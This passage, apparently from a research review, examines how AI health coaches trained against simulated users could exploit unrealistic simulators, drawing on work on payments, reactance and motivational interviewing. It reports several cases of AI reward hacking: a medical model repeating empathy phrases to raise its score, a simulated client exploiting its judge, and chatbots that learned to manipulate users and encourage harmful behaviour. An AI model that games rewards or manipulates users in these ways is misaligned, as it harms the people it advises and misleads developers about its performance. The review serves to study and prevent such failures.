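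The step trials show little sign that small payments backfire as they did with the charity collectors. The median payment in the newer review was $1.19 a day. All five trials that paid people for at least 24 weeks increased activity, including one in Singapore that offered about 61 cents a day. Larger payments tended to have larger effects, which fits the charity experiment, but modest payments usually worked better than no payment.

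### Has a coach learned to overpay?

There seems to be no published case of a coach that learned to overpay because its simulated users lacked crowding-out. The learning programs in Trella and colleagues' survey of mobile health choose messages or step goals, not payments. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016) describes a coach that picks whichever text message is most likely to increase the next day's activity. The paper mentions financial incentives only as something others had tried. A company that pays for steps might adjust its rewards with a simulator and never publish the results, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that nobody has made the mistake.

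If a coach can choose payments, the designer has to decide how simulated users behave after the payments stop, and recent trials provide less evidence about this. In the older review, 18 of 23 trials measured activity after payments stopped, compared with eight of 29 in the newer one, where this follow-up averaged 7.3 weeks. TRIPPA's difference between cash and a tracker alone appeared six months after the last payment, and most of these trials would have ended too early to find it.

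## How do people react to pressure that a simulator treats as harmless?

A coach that has no money to offer can still choose whether to suggest, recommend or order a walk. Training it on simulated users who lack reactance, the urge to resist pressure, gives it no incentive to be polite.

### Brehm's theory of reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) lists the theory's four parts as freedom, threat, reactance and restoration.

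A freedom is something a person believes they can do, feel or think. For example, a man home from work believes he can spend the evening on the sofa. A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, such as the message "You must walk 3,000 steps before 8 pm." The more he values his evenings on the sofa, the stronger his reactance should be.

He can restore the freedom directly by staying on the sofa, even if he had been planning a walk. He can also restore it indirectly, by deciding that evenings on the sofa are better than he had realised, by deciding that the coach is stupid, or by taking the walk and then ignoring the coach's advice about food. A coach that learns only from step counts would miss most of these indirect reactions.

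According to reactance theory, people don't react to the loss of a freedom they never thought they had, so a patient who never considered her exercises optional should not resent a firm reminder to do them. But *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, notes that reactance can occur even when people don't particularly want the freedom.

Some people are also more prone to reactance than others. Reynolds-Tylus reports that people who are more prone to it are more likely to smoke and to take sexual risks. The people a health coach most needs to reach may therefore be the ones who respond worst to pressure.

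### How do researchers measure it?

Brehm believed nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers often blamed reactance when a message failed, without checking whether anyone had felt it.

In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four accounts of reactance in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. The accounts were anger alone, counter-arguing alone, anger and counter-arguing with separate effects, and a single reaction that combines them. The combined account fitted best, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people also supported it.

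In this method, people read a message and rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them feel, from 0 to 4. They also write down whatever they were thinking as they read. Research assistants split the text into separate thoughts, remove the feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the negative thoughts that remain.

Researchers usually measure the threat to freedom separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." The separate measure matters because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar or an ugly font.

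### Why reactance is different from burden

Burden grows with the number of messages, while reactance depends on how controlling they feel. Suppose a gentle coach sends a friendly suggestion at all five decision times every day, and a blunt coach sends "Stop making excuses and walk" once a week. Under the HeartSteps V2 formula, the dosage would approach 20 for the gentle coach and never rise much above 1.2 for the blunt one. A penalty based on dosage would hardly affect the blunt coach, although its users may well be angrier.

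Burden and reactance also need different remedies. A week without messages gives some relief to a user who is tired of them, but a user who dislikes the coach's tone will still dislike it when the next order arrives. The two can overlap, since the tenth gentle reminder about the same walk may start to feel like an order. A trial could separate their effects by randomising the wording of messages independently of their number.

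### What does controlling language do?

In a typical experiment, some people read a forceful health message with phrases such as "you must", and others read a milder version with words such as "perhaps". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies published since 2005. Forceful language increased anger (r = 0.21) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17). If equal numbers of people read each version, a correlation of 0.21 means the average reader of the forceful message was angrier than about two-thirds of those who read the milder one.

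Angrier readers were also less persuaded (r = −0.23). Experimenters normally assign the versions at random, so the effect of forceful language on anger is causal, but the link between anger and persuasion is only a correlation. A committed drinker, for example, may be angry at an anti-drinking message and unmoved by it, however politely it is written.

*Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and persuasion. Even if anger causes the loss of persuasion, multiplying the two correlations gives an indirect effect of only about −0.05. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern, though results varied a lot between studies.

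Leaving even an effect this small out of a simulator may be risky. The experimenters wrote messages that a health campaign might plausibly use, but training favors whatever wording scores best. If the simulator doesn't penalize harshness, the coach may choose messages harsher than any in these studies and send them every day. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues also suspect that repeated exposure to bossy messages could make people resist health advice in general.

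Warnings are not necessarily controlling. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found no significant difference in reactance between messages about what people lose by ignoring advice and messages about what they gain by following it (r = −0.02). So the therapy-patient model, in which a stronger warning never backfires, may be less wrong about a calm warning that quitting will limit the patient's recovery than about an order to continue.

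Most of these experiments compare forceful messages with mild ones, so they can't show whether a forceful message is worse than saying nothing, which is always an option for a coach. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure* describes a recycling experiment with 143 people that included a control group. People who read a highly threatening message had less favorable attitudes toward recycling and weaker intentions to recycle than the control group.

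Such reversals may be uncommon. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) found no evidence across studies that the messages backfire, despite the possible reactance mentioned in the title. A simulator should allow for messages that do harm without treating every firm message as harmful.

### Does it help to say that the choice is the user's?

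A coach could try to soften an order by reminding the user that they are free to ignore it. In one experiment that Reynolds-Tylus describes, students felt less threatened by a message about physical activity when it ended with such a reminder. In another, on recycling, the reminder helped after a forceful message but made no difference after a mild one. A reminder also failed in a study of radio advertisements for organ donation, perhaps because it was under ten words long, while those in earlier studies had more than fifty.

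*Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages* tested messages about exercise and nutrition on 394 people and found that the reminder reduced reactance equally well whether it came before or after the message.

The evidence that these reminders change behaviour is weaker than it looks. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with a total of 19,528 people. In these experiments, a request, such as one for bus fare, ended by telling people that they were free to refuse. The phrase appeared to increase compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, but in the seven studies with a low risk of bias the estimate fell to 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The effect was also stronger for face-to-face requests, which apps don't make.

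Giving people a real choice may work better than telling them they have one. Reynolds-Tylus cites an experiment in which people felt less threatened by skin-cancer advice that gave them two options, such as sunscreen or protective clothing, than by advice that gave them one. The difference was larger when the language was more controlling. A walking coach could offer a walk now or after dinner.

### What happens when counsellors push?

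Most of the language experiments measured reactions to a written message. Counselling studies show how people respond to pressure in a conversation, where they can argue back.

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to two sessions of confrontational or client-centred counselling, or to a waiting list. Clients resisted significantly more when the counsellor was confrontational. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the confrontational style caused the extra resistance.

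The evidence about drinking is less clear. Counselling reduced drinking by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted a year, but the two counselling styles did not differ in overall effect. With 42 people in three groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Clients whose counsellors confronted them more drank more a year later (r = 0.65), but this correlation may have arisen because counsellors confronted the clients who were least willing to change.

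*Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* addressed this problem earlier, in a pair of studies. In the first, videotapes showed that clients were more likely to resist just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely to resist just after the therapist supported them. In the second, therapists deliberately alternated between periods with and without teaching and confronting. Clients resisted more when therapists did more of both, so the therapists' behaviour was at least part of the cause. Teaching had this effect as well as confronting, which matters because a coach can lecture people without giving an order.

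*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 people, mostly about alcohol and other drugs. Counsellors who more often confronted clients, warned them or gave unrequested advice heard more "sustain talk", which is what clients say in favour of staying the same (r = 0.16). Clients with more sustain talk had worse outcomes later (r = 0.19).

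These correlations are small, and Magill and colleagues point out that they don't show causation. A client who defends smoking for ten minutes may provoke a warning that a more willing client wouldn't. The counsellors in these trials were also trained and monitored, so they rarely confronted anyone. Language models may do so more often. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) found that three small models confronted clients in 24% to 60% of their replies to sustain talk.

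Sustain talk is not a reliable sign of pressure, either. It correlated more strongly with good motivational interviewing (r = 0.40) than with confrontation. This may be partly because longer sessions contain more of both, but good counsellors also encourage clients to discuss reasons for and against changing. The proportion of change talk was more informative, since clients with a higher proportion later showed less of the risky behaviour (r = −0.16).

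### A simple response rule

A simulator can include reactance by subtracting it from a message's persuasive effect:

extra steps = persuasion − w × perceived control

The weight w is how strongly the user reacts to feeling controlled. Let f be the forcefulness of the wording, from 0 for no message to 10 for a harsh order. Suppose persuasion is 40f steps and perceived control is f², so that a recommendation feels only slightly controlling but an order feels very much so. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the best wording depends on w.

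| Forcefulness | Example | Extra steps, w = 0 | Extra steps, w = 1 | Extra steps, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "A walk might be nice today." | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| 4 | "Try a ten-minute walk at 3 pm." | 160 | 144 | 80 |
| 6 | "You should go for a walk now." | 240 | 204 | 60 |
| 8 | "You must go for a walk now." | 320 | 256 | 0 |
| 10 | "Walk now. No more excuses." | 400 | 300 | −100 |

When w is zero, stronger wording always produces more steps, so the coach learns to send the harshest message available. When w is 5, the best level is 4, and the user walks less with the harshest message than with no message. If w is 5 for real users, a coach trained with w set to zero is exploiting the simulator.

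Reactance favours moderate wording only if its weight, w, is above 2. The extra steps are 40f − wf², which is highest at f = 20/w. When w is 2 or less, that point is at or beyond the top of the scale, so the harshest message is still the best. A developer who adds only a little reactance could end up with the same coach as before.

People also differ in how they react. If half of users have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 9, the best single level is still 4, and it adds an average of 80 steps. A coach that knew each user's weight would add an average of 172 steps by sending the harshest message to the tolerant users, whose weight is 1, and a message at about level 2 to the rest. But it would have to try harsh messages on people who hate them to find out who is tolerant.

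Perceived control is the hardest part to get right. Petrova reports that the number of threatening features in a message, such as commands and exclamation marks, did not predict how strongly people reacted, so there is little support for a simulator that adds a penalty for each "must". Developers could instead ask real people how controlling a range of messages feels, and randomise the same messages in a trial to measure their effect on walking. The published correlations can't be used to set w because they mostly concern feelings, attitudes and intentions rather than steps.

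A real trial could reveal direct reactance much sooner than the gradual loss of motivation from payments, because at w = 5, users who receive the harshest message walk less that same day. Indirect reactance could take longer to notice, because a user who obeys today but thinks less of the coach will still have a good step count. The rule above cannot represent this lost goodwill. A simulator could add a trust level that falls after controlling messages, with lower trust making later messages less effective, even polite ones.

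Some simulated users built from language models react to pressure. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*, Mahmood (2025) created synthetic smokers, some of them modelled on people who had talked to a chatbot about quitting. The synthetic smokers used 54% less motivational language with a confrontational chatbot than with one that followed motivational interviewing. With the motivational interviewing chatbot, how much motivational language they used also correlated with how much the real smokers they imitated had used (r = 0.57).

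The 106 real smokers in the study talked only to a chatbot that followed motivational interviewing in 98% of its utterances, so their conversations can't show whether confrontation would have reduced their own motivational language by 54%, 10% or 90%. Synthetic smokers like these could help a developer reject an openly hostile coach, but not decide how firm a coach should be.

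## What happens when a language-model coach trains on clients who agree too easily?

A conversational coach can push harder than one that picks from prewritten messages, because it can answer every objection. Whether training teaches it to push depends on how the simulated client reacts, and clients played by language models tend to give in quickly. In theory, a coach rewarded for getting clients to agree would learn to skip listening and go straight to advice, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this. Researchers have instead trained coaches on scores for good counselling. In the clearest such experiment, a coach whose simulated client never changed largely stopped improving, but it did not abandon good counselling.

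### How motivational interviewing works and how researchers score it

Many conversational health coaches follow motivational interviewing, or MI. Most smokers have reasons both to quit and to keep smoking, which MI counsellors call ambivalence. To draw out the reasons to quit, an MI counsellor asks open questions, affirms the client's strengths, reflects back what the client has said and sums up from time to time. A simple reflection repeats the client's meaning, while a complex one adds something the client implied, such as a worry behind a joke.

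*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks: engaging the client, focusing on a topic, evoking the client's own reasons for change, and planning. Planning too early is a mistake because the client doesn't yet have a reason to follow the plan. When a client argues for staying the same, the counsellor should "roll with resistance", which means acknowledging the objection without arguing against it or dropping the subject.

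The standard scoring tool is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. A coder rates a session from 1 to 5 for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, empathy and partnership. *MIThinker* (2026), which presents a method for training an MI counsellor, describes the ends of two of these scales. A counsellor who ignores what the client says in favour of changing gets 1 for cultivating change talk, and one who makes a marked and consistent effort to strengthen such talk gets 5. A counsellor who keeps drawing out arguments for the status quo gets 1 for softening sustain talk. Coders also count behaviours such as reflections, questions and attempts to persuade or confront.

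Researchers score the client's side of the conversation too, usually by the percentage of change talk. A client who makes six statements in favour of quitting and four in favour of smoking scores 60%.

A developer can reward a coach for adherence, meaning how well it follows motivational interviewing (MI), or for an outcome, such as the client agreeing to a plan.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

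Suppose a coach earns 1 point if the client agrees to a plan and loses 0.01 for each reply, to discourage overly long conversations. One version of the coach gives advice and asks for agreement in its second reply. Another uses its first eleven replies to draw out the client's reasons and proposes a plan in the twelfth. The percentages below are invented.

| Client | Agrees after quick advice | Agrees after listening | Average reward, quick advice | Average reward, listening |
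|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to almost anything | 95% | 95% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Ambivalent | 20% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 |

With the agreeable client, listening only lowers the score by 0.10 points, so training favours quick advice. If real clients resemble the ambivalent one, the coach has exploited the simulator. Without the length penalty, the two versions would tie on the agreeable client, and nothing in training would keep the coach listening. A discount factor or a limit on the number of replies would favour quick advice in much the same way as the penalty.

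Agreement is also a proxy reward for behavior change. A real smoker may say yes just to get rid of the coach, then smoke ten minutes later. A simulation that stops when the conversation ends would count this as a success.

Rewarding adherence removes the incentive to rush but creates a different problem: a coach that meets only easy clients stops learning before it can handle difficult people. Many developers train language models on pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely. If a client says, "I've decided to quit on Monday," almost any friendly reply scores well, so the coach has little to learn from comparing two of them. If a client says, "My grandfather smoked until he was 90," a reply that quotes cancer statistics scores much lower than one that reflects the remark, and the coach can learn from the difference. With only easy clients, the coach soon runs out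 of such pairs. This isn't an exploit in the sense defined earlier, since the coach gains nothing from bad behaviour.

### How agreeable are simulated clients?

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated clients with 86 clients in demonstration videos of good motivational interviewing. It counted how many turns each client took to become motivated to change.

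| Client | Average turns to become motivated | Motivated within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Told only which behaviour is the problem | 6.6 | 100% |
| Given an example session | 7.6 | 100% |
| Given a profile | 9.8 | 96% |
| Given a profile and a list of possible actions | 9.9 | 94% |
| Controlled by Yang and colleagues' rules | 18.6 | 69% |
| Actors in the videos | 27.6 | 48% |

Under the rules, a simulated client becomes motivated only after the counsellor mentions the specific reason in its profile. The rules also determine whether the client denies, blames, hesitates or accepts, based partly on how often the clients in the videos responded in each way.

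Telling a language model to be difficult had surprisingly little effect. Yang and colleagues asked experts to rate how receptive some of the clients were on a scale from 1 to 5. Among clients meant to be at level 1, those with a profile and a list of actions averaged 5.0, while those under the rules averaged 1.3.

The comparison has weaknesses. The people in the videos were actors talking to human counsellors, while the simulated clients talked to GPT-3.5, which also played the clients and is now very old. But researchers still report the same problem with newer models. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) write in *PatientAct* that simulated therapy clients disclose too readily, accept new ways of seeing their problems without resistance and resolve their core issues in a single session.

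*Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated client called ResistClient, built by a different team from the one that built the ADAPT simulator. The team had a language model rewrite parts of 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions so that clients resisted when a counsellor's remark touched a weak spot. They then trained a small model on the rewritten sessions and taught it to reason about the client's history and situation before deciding how to react.

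In the main comparison, the same counselling model talked to four kinds of simulated client. Patient-Psi, which works from a psychological profile, cooperated in 88% of its replies. AnnaAgent, which adds random emotions, cooperated in 79%. Yang and colleagues' client cooperated in 62% and ResistClient in 61%. Experts rated ResistClient the most realistic, at 2.39 out of 3, compared with 1.87 for Patient-Psi.

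Liu and colleagues don't report a cooperation rate for real clients, so 61% could be too low or still too high. A client who refused everything would score 0% and look even more challenging. The realism ratings do suggest that 88% is too high.

Liu and colleagues next had eight language models counsel ResistClient, which resisted in 38% to 52% of its replies. ResistClient also resisted 38% of the time when it answered counsellors' lines from the original sessions, so most of the resistance seems to be built into the client. The models' own mistakes may account for no more than about 14 percentage points, and for almost none for the best models.

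Mahmood had the same trouble with agreeable clients while developing the synthetic smokers described earlier. The first version had no backstory and was too eager to change. Adding backstories helped, and smokers with severe stress and several failed attempts to quit produced 44% sustain talk, compared with 9% for smokers who had recently begun to worry about their health.

The synthetic copies of real smokers were still too positive. On average, 76% of their motivational statements favoured change, compared with 59% for the real smokers. Some real smokers scored below 40% while their copies scored above 60%. The correlation between the copies and the real smokers was 0.57, but the prompt had given each copy a percentage to aim for. Without that instruction, the correlation was 0.22.

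The 54% drop in motivational language mentioned earlier applies only to copies of the least motivated smokers, whose change talk fell from 48% to 22% with the confrontational chatbot. Change talk from copies of the most motivated smokers fell from 80% to 68%, a 15% drop. Even with the confrontational chatbot, these copies sounded keener to quit than the average real smoker did with a good counsellor.

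### Can a bully win over simulated smokers?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agreeable simulated clients can be used to distinguish good counselling from bad. They built two versions each of 83 simulated smokers, based on conversations between real smokers and MIBot, Mahmood's motivational interviewing chatbot. The ordinary version had a complete profile and a single prompt. The other version, Evoke-Sim, revealed one piece of information at a time, and only if the counsellor asked for it properly.

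Three chatbots counselled both versions. The first was instructed to be persuasive and confrontational, the second was MIBot, and the third, MI-Evoke, was designed specifically to draw out a client's reasons to change. GPT-5.2 played every part. The table shows how many smokers committed to a next step.

| Counsellor | Ordinary simulated smokers | Evoke-Sim smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational chatbot | 89% | 0% |
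| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

Among ordinary simulated smokers, MIBot beat the confrontational chatbot by about four people out of 83, which could easily be chance. A developer who rewarded commitment would have almost no reason to prefer MIBot.

This is the closest evidence for the suspected exploit, but Zhu and colleagues did not train any of the counsellors, so their experiment can't show what a coach would learn. The confrontational chatbot was also slower than MI-Evoke, averaging 27 turns compared with about 18, while MIBot averaged 29. MI-Evoke had an unfair advantage, though, because it received signals about how far the conversation had progressed. Even with agreeable clients, a coach might learn a style like MI-Evoke's through training if it starts out close enough to that style to try it.

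The experiment also shows that agreeable clients can distort an adherence score. A language model rated the confrontational chatbot 3.9 out of 5 for cultivating change talk with the ordinary smokers, but only 1.1 with the Evoke-Sim smokers. The ordinary smokers presumably produced change talk unprompted, and the rater credited the chatbot for it. The chatbot's scores for partnership and empathy stayed low with both groups, so its average with the ordinary smokers was 2.2, far below MIBot's 4.7. A developer who rewards adherence should therefore use several scales.

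Evoke-Sim's perfect rejection of the bully is less impressive than it looks because a rule makes the client refuse or argue for smoking if the counsellor breaks MI principles. The rules may also make clients too resistant to decent counselling. Zhu and colleagues kept only profiles of smokers who had been willing to consider a next step when they talked to MIBot, yet only 23% of the Evoke-Sim versions committed to one with the same chatbot. Considering a step is easier than committing to it, but the gap is large.

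### Has training for a client's approval damaged a coach?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a related case in which chatbots were trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom discussed personal problems such as the temptation to use drugs. The chatbots learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in users who would reward them for it, while still giving other users appropriate advice.

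This shows that training on simulated reactions can corrupt a chatbot that gives personal advice. But the users in that experiment rewarded bad advice, whereas an agreeable client would accept good and bad advice equally. The chatbot was also not an MI coach, and the experiment did not measure MI.

Some developers use a simulated person's reactions as the reward. In *RLVER* (2025), the simulated user rates its feelings from 0 to 1 after every reply, and the model learns to raise that score. The paper reports that this makes models more empathetic. The same reward would be risky for a health coach, since a smoker may feel better when told that one more cigarette won't matter.

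Two other projects had problems with rewards that did not depend on the client's agreement:

- Early in its training, the medical model in *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated sympathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving patients little information. The developers noticed because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day.
- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model that learned from conversations with simulated patients. Its reward kept rising, but its performance on MindEval, a separate test, rose and then fell.

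In the second project, the model exploited the same patterns when it trained on single replies with no simulated patient. A more realistic patient would probably not have fixed the problem, because the scoring model was easy to fool.

The claim that agreeable clients teach an MI coach to abandon MI is therefore untested. A developer could test it fairly easily by training two copies of the same model to obtain commitments, one from ordinary simulated smokers and the other from more resistant ones, and then comparing how well each copy follows MI with new clients.

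### DACT: a client that trains to be difficult

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a coach and its simulated client at the same time, rewarding the coach for adherence. The method, DACT, starts with two copies of a medium-sized open model, one for each role. Both first learn from conversations in which two older models played coach and client. Training then runs for 13 rounds.

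In each round, the program builds three dialogue trees. A conversation runs normally up to a chosen point, where the coach writes three alternative replies and the client writes three answers to each. The coach and client then repeat this step for every answer, so each tree ends in 81 branches and contains 30 alternative coach replies to score.

Another language model acts as the judge, in three steps:

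1. It decides whether the client's last message was engaged, ambivalent, resistant, emotional or merely informative.
2. It labels every sentence of the coach's reply with one of 17 functions. Six of these follow MI, three are neutral and eight are violations, such as unsolicited advice, leading questions and planning too soon.
3. It explains its reasoning and then scores the reply from 1 to 5 for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy.

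The first step matters because whether a reply is good depends on the client. An ambivalent client might welcome a question about why they want to change, while someone who has just burst into tears needs the coach to acknowledge their feelings first.

A reply also gets credit for what follows. Its value on each scale, Q, is its own score plus a discounted average of the values that come after it:

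Q(reply) = score + γ × average Q of the client's answers

The client's answers have no score of their own, so an answer's value is just the value of the coach's next replies, discounted by γ again. If γ is 0.9, an open question that scores 3 and leads to replies with an average value of 4.5 is worth 3 + 0.81 × 4.5 = 6.6. A smoother reply that scores 4 but leads to replies with an average value of 3 is worth 4 + 0.81 × 3 = 6.4, so the coach learns to prefer the open question.

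Two coach replies form a training pair only if one scores at least as high as the other on all three scales and higher on at least one. This prevents the coach from raising its empathy score by giving up on change. The client trains on the same trees with the preferences reversed, so it learns to give the answers that lead to the coach's worst results.

### What did the difficult client achieve?

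Long and colleagues also trained a coach with a client frozen in its initial state. They tested both coaches on 20 new personas played by the DACT client from round 8. The table shows the average of the three MI scores. Before this training, the coach scored 2.57.

| Round | Coach with frozen client | Coach with co-trained client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
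| 10 | 3.11 | 3.89 |
| 12 | 3.10 | 4.25 |

The coach trained with the frozen client stayed near 3.1, as expected if it had nothing more to learn from that client. Its empathy score was only slightly lower than the other coach's, at 4.24 compared with 4.49. The largest difference was in softening sustain talk, where it scored 2.71 compared with the other coach's 4.43.

But the coach trained with the frozen client did not abandon MI. Violations fell from 39% of the coach's sentences before training to between 1% and 2% with the frozen client and 0.4% with the co-trained client. The coach with the frozen client had learned to avoid clear mistakes but not to handle difficult moments well.

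The frozen client was not especially agreeable. In a test with the untrained coach, the judge classified 80% of the client's messages as ambivalent and fewer than 5% as engaged. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a client never changes. Training would probably stall sooner with a client who agreed to everything, but Long and colleagues didn't test one.

The test may also exaggerate the benefit of co-training the client. The co-trained coach practised against the round-8 client in round 9, and most of its lead appeared from then on. The coach with the frozen client had never encountered that client. The co-trained coach also did well with three unfamiliar clients, but the main comparison on those clients leaves out the coach with the frozen client, so the size of the advantage there is unknown.

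The client became difficult mainly by getting emotional, rather than by resisting as one might expect. By round 8, 83% of its messages were emotional, while resistant messages never exceeded 12% in any round. The judge's rules give low scores to a coach that asks an upset client about change, so the client could easily lower the coach's score by showing strong emotion. In effect, it had learned to exploit the judge. This still gave the coach useful practice, but mostly with upset clients rather than stubborn ones.

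Long and colleagues also compared the DACT coach with GPT-5.5, a commercial model with no special training for the task. GPT-5.5 received either the DACT coach's prompt or a longer one that included the judge's scoring rules. The table shows the percentage of sentences that violated MI.

| Client | DACT coach | GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | GPT-5.5, scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 0% | about 1% | about 2% |
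| Emotional | 0.3% | 8% | 7% |
| DACT client from round 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 16% |
| Resistant | 0.7% | 28% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 almost never broke MI principles with the ambivalent client, but more than a quarter of its sentences broke them with the resistant client. Giving it the scoring rules didn't help much. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a coach's record with easy clients is a poor guide to its behaviour with difficult ones.

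The DACT coach's figures deserve some suspicion because the judge that trained it also graded it, and a coach can learn to avoid what a particular judge notices. With the ambivalent client, GPT-5.5 given the scoring rules also scored slightly higher on average than the DACT coach, so special training was no advantage there.

### Training a coach not to confront

Chen and colleagues found that penalising a coach for being pushy has a drawback. They scored replies to sustain talk on two scales, one for maintaining the client's goal of change and one for respecting the client's position and autonomy. A reply that rolls with resistance does both, while confrontation does only the first and capitulation only the second.

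The three small models capitulated in only 3% to 9% of their replies, compared with 24% to 60% for confrontation. Both ranges come from a setting that makes replies more varied and brings out more mistakes. When one of the models, Qwen3-8B, always gave its most likely reply, it rolled with resistance 85% of the time.

They then trained the models on pairs of replies in which the worse reply was a confrontation, a capitulation or a mixture of the two. A judge compared each trained model's replies with those of the original model. A score of 50% means no change. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

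| Change to the model | Better at keeping the goal alive | Better at respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Training against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| Training against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Training against both | 42% | 58% |
| An instruction to roll with resistance, no training | 45% | 81% |

Training against confrontation made the model more respectful but worse at pursuing the goal. In one conversation, a client defended drinking five or six beers over an evening. The original model pointed out that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it, while the trained model told the client they had made a good point. The other two models also became worse at pursuing the goal, and one of them didn't become measurably more respectful.

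Training against capitulation changed very little because the models rarely capitulated, so they had few such mistakes to learn from. Training with DACT's frozen client seems to have stalled for a similar reason.

The instruction did better than any of the training. It produced the largest gain in respect, and its small loss on the goal scale could be due to chance. So a developer whose coach is too pushy should probably try a better prompt before training against confrontation. Chen and colleagues tested only single replies to existing transcripts, though, and the instruction's effect might fade over a long conversation.

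### Do people agree with the judges?

The results from DACT and from Chen and colleagues depend on language-model judges. Long and colleagues asked one trained MI practitioner to choose the better reply in 80 pairs without seeing the judge's choices. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 pairs, or 78%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked the pairs with the largest score differences in each sampled round, so the 78% may overstate agreement on ordinary pairs.

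The practitioner agreed with the judge on 90% of pairs in round 3, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. There were only 20 pairs per round, so the pattern is uncertain. But most of the co-trained coach's lead came in the later rounds, when agreement was lower, so some of that lead may reflect the judge's preferences rather than better counselling.

Chen and colleagues used three coders with two years of counselling training. The coders barely agreed on whether a reply continued to pursue the goal (κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed more on whether it respected the client's autonomy (κ = 0.42). One coder tended to count pushy replies as persistent. When the judge and the majority of coders both had a preference, they agreed in 76% of comparisons on the goal and 71% on autonomy. The disagreement among trained coders about what counts as persisting and what counts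 as pushing makes it hard to train a coach to do one without the other.

### What happens with real people?

Neither DACT nor Chen and colleagues' models have results with real clients. The best human evidence in this area concerns MIBot, which follows a prompt and did not train on simulated clients. In Mahmood's study, 106 smokers each had one conversation with MIBot, and a week later their confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no control group and excluded people who were already confident, so some of the rise could have happened without the conversation.

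Smokers who talked to MIBot produced about as much change talk as clients in good sessions with human counsellors, but only 11% gave it a perfect score for empathy, compared with 48% for human counsellors. Although 92% liked the chatbot, only 66% found it helpful, and some complained that it was too accepting and didn't push them enough.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model learned to interview new patients by practising on simulated ones, and its improvements held up when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the conversations. The simulator correctly predicted which clinical skills would improve, but not by how much.

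That is encouraging for simulated training in general, but less so for health coaching. An intake interview mainly gathers information, so the patient has less to resist than a smoker whose coach wants them to quit. A psychiatrist playing a patient also has no habit of their own to give up.

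## Can a policy be tested on simulators that disagree about motivation?

A developer rarely knows how fast real users will tire of prompts or how much they will resent being told what to do. The developer can account for this by testing each coaching policy on simulator variants, copies of a simulated user that differ only in how they react. If the ranking of the policies changes between variants, the best choice depends on a reaction that the developer has to measure or judge.

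The test requires few resources, and such reversals have appeared in published versions of it. But a developer can't choose a policy from the test alone, because the result depends on which variants they include and how they combine the scores.

### How to run the test

1. Choose one or more parameters for each reaction the coach could provoke. Habituation needs the amount by which each message weakens the next, and a rate of recovery. Burden needs the amount each prompt adds to the risk of leaving. Reactance needs a weight on how controlling a message feels, and crowding-out needs the share of their own motivation that a user loses with each paid day.
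2. Set a plausible range for each parameter, using trials where they exist. People in the trials of step payments usually walked more than the comparison groups even after payments ended, so the range for crowding-out should include a small gain in motivation as well as a loss.
3. Build the variants. Start with copies that change one parameter at a time, then add combinations. Five parameters at three levels each make 243 variants.
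4. Run every policy in every variant, and continue for some time after any payments stop.
5. Look for reversals, where one policy beats another in some variants and loses to it in others.
6. Inspect each policy's behaviour as well as its return, including the number of prompts per day, the share of prompts that offer payment and the share worded as orders.

Changing one parameter at a time shows which missing reaction a policy exploits. The range of values tested has to be wide enough to include the point where the ranking changes. In the earlier example of forceful wording, the harshest message was best until the reactance weight rose above 2. A developer who tried weights from 0 to 1 would see no change in the ranking and might wrongly conclude that reactance doesn't matter.

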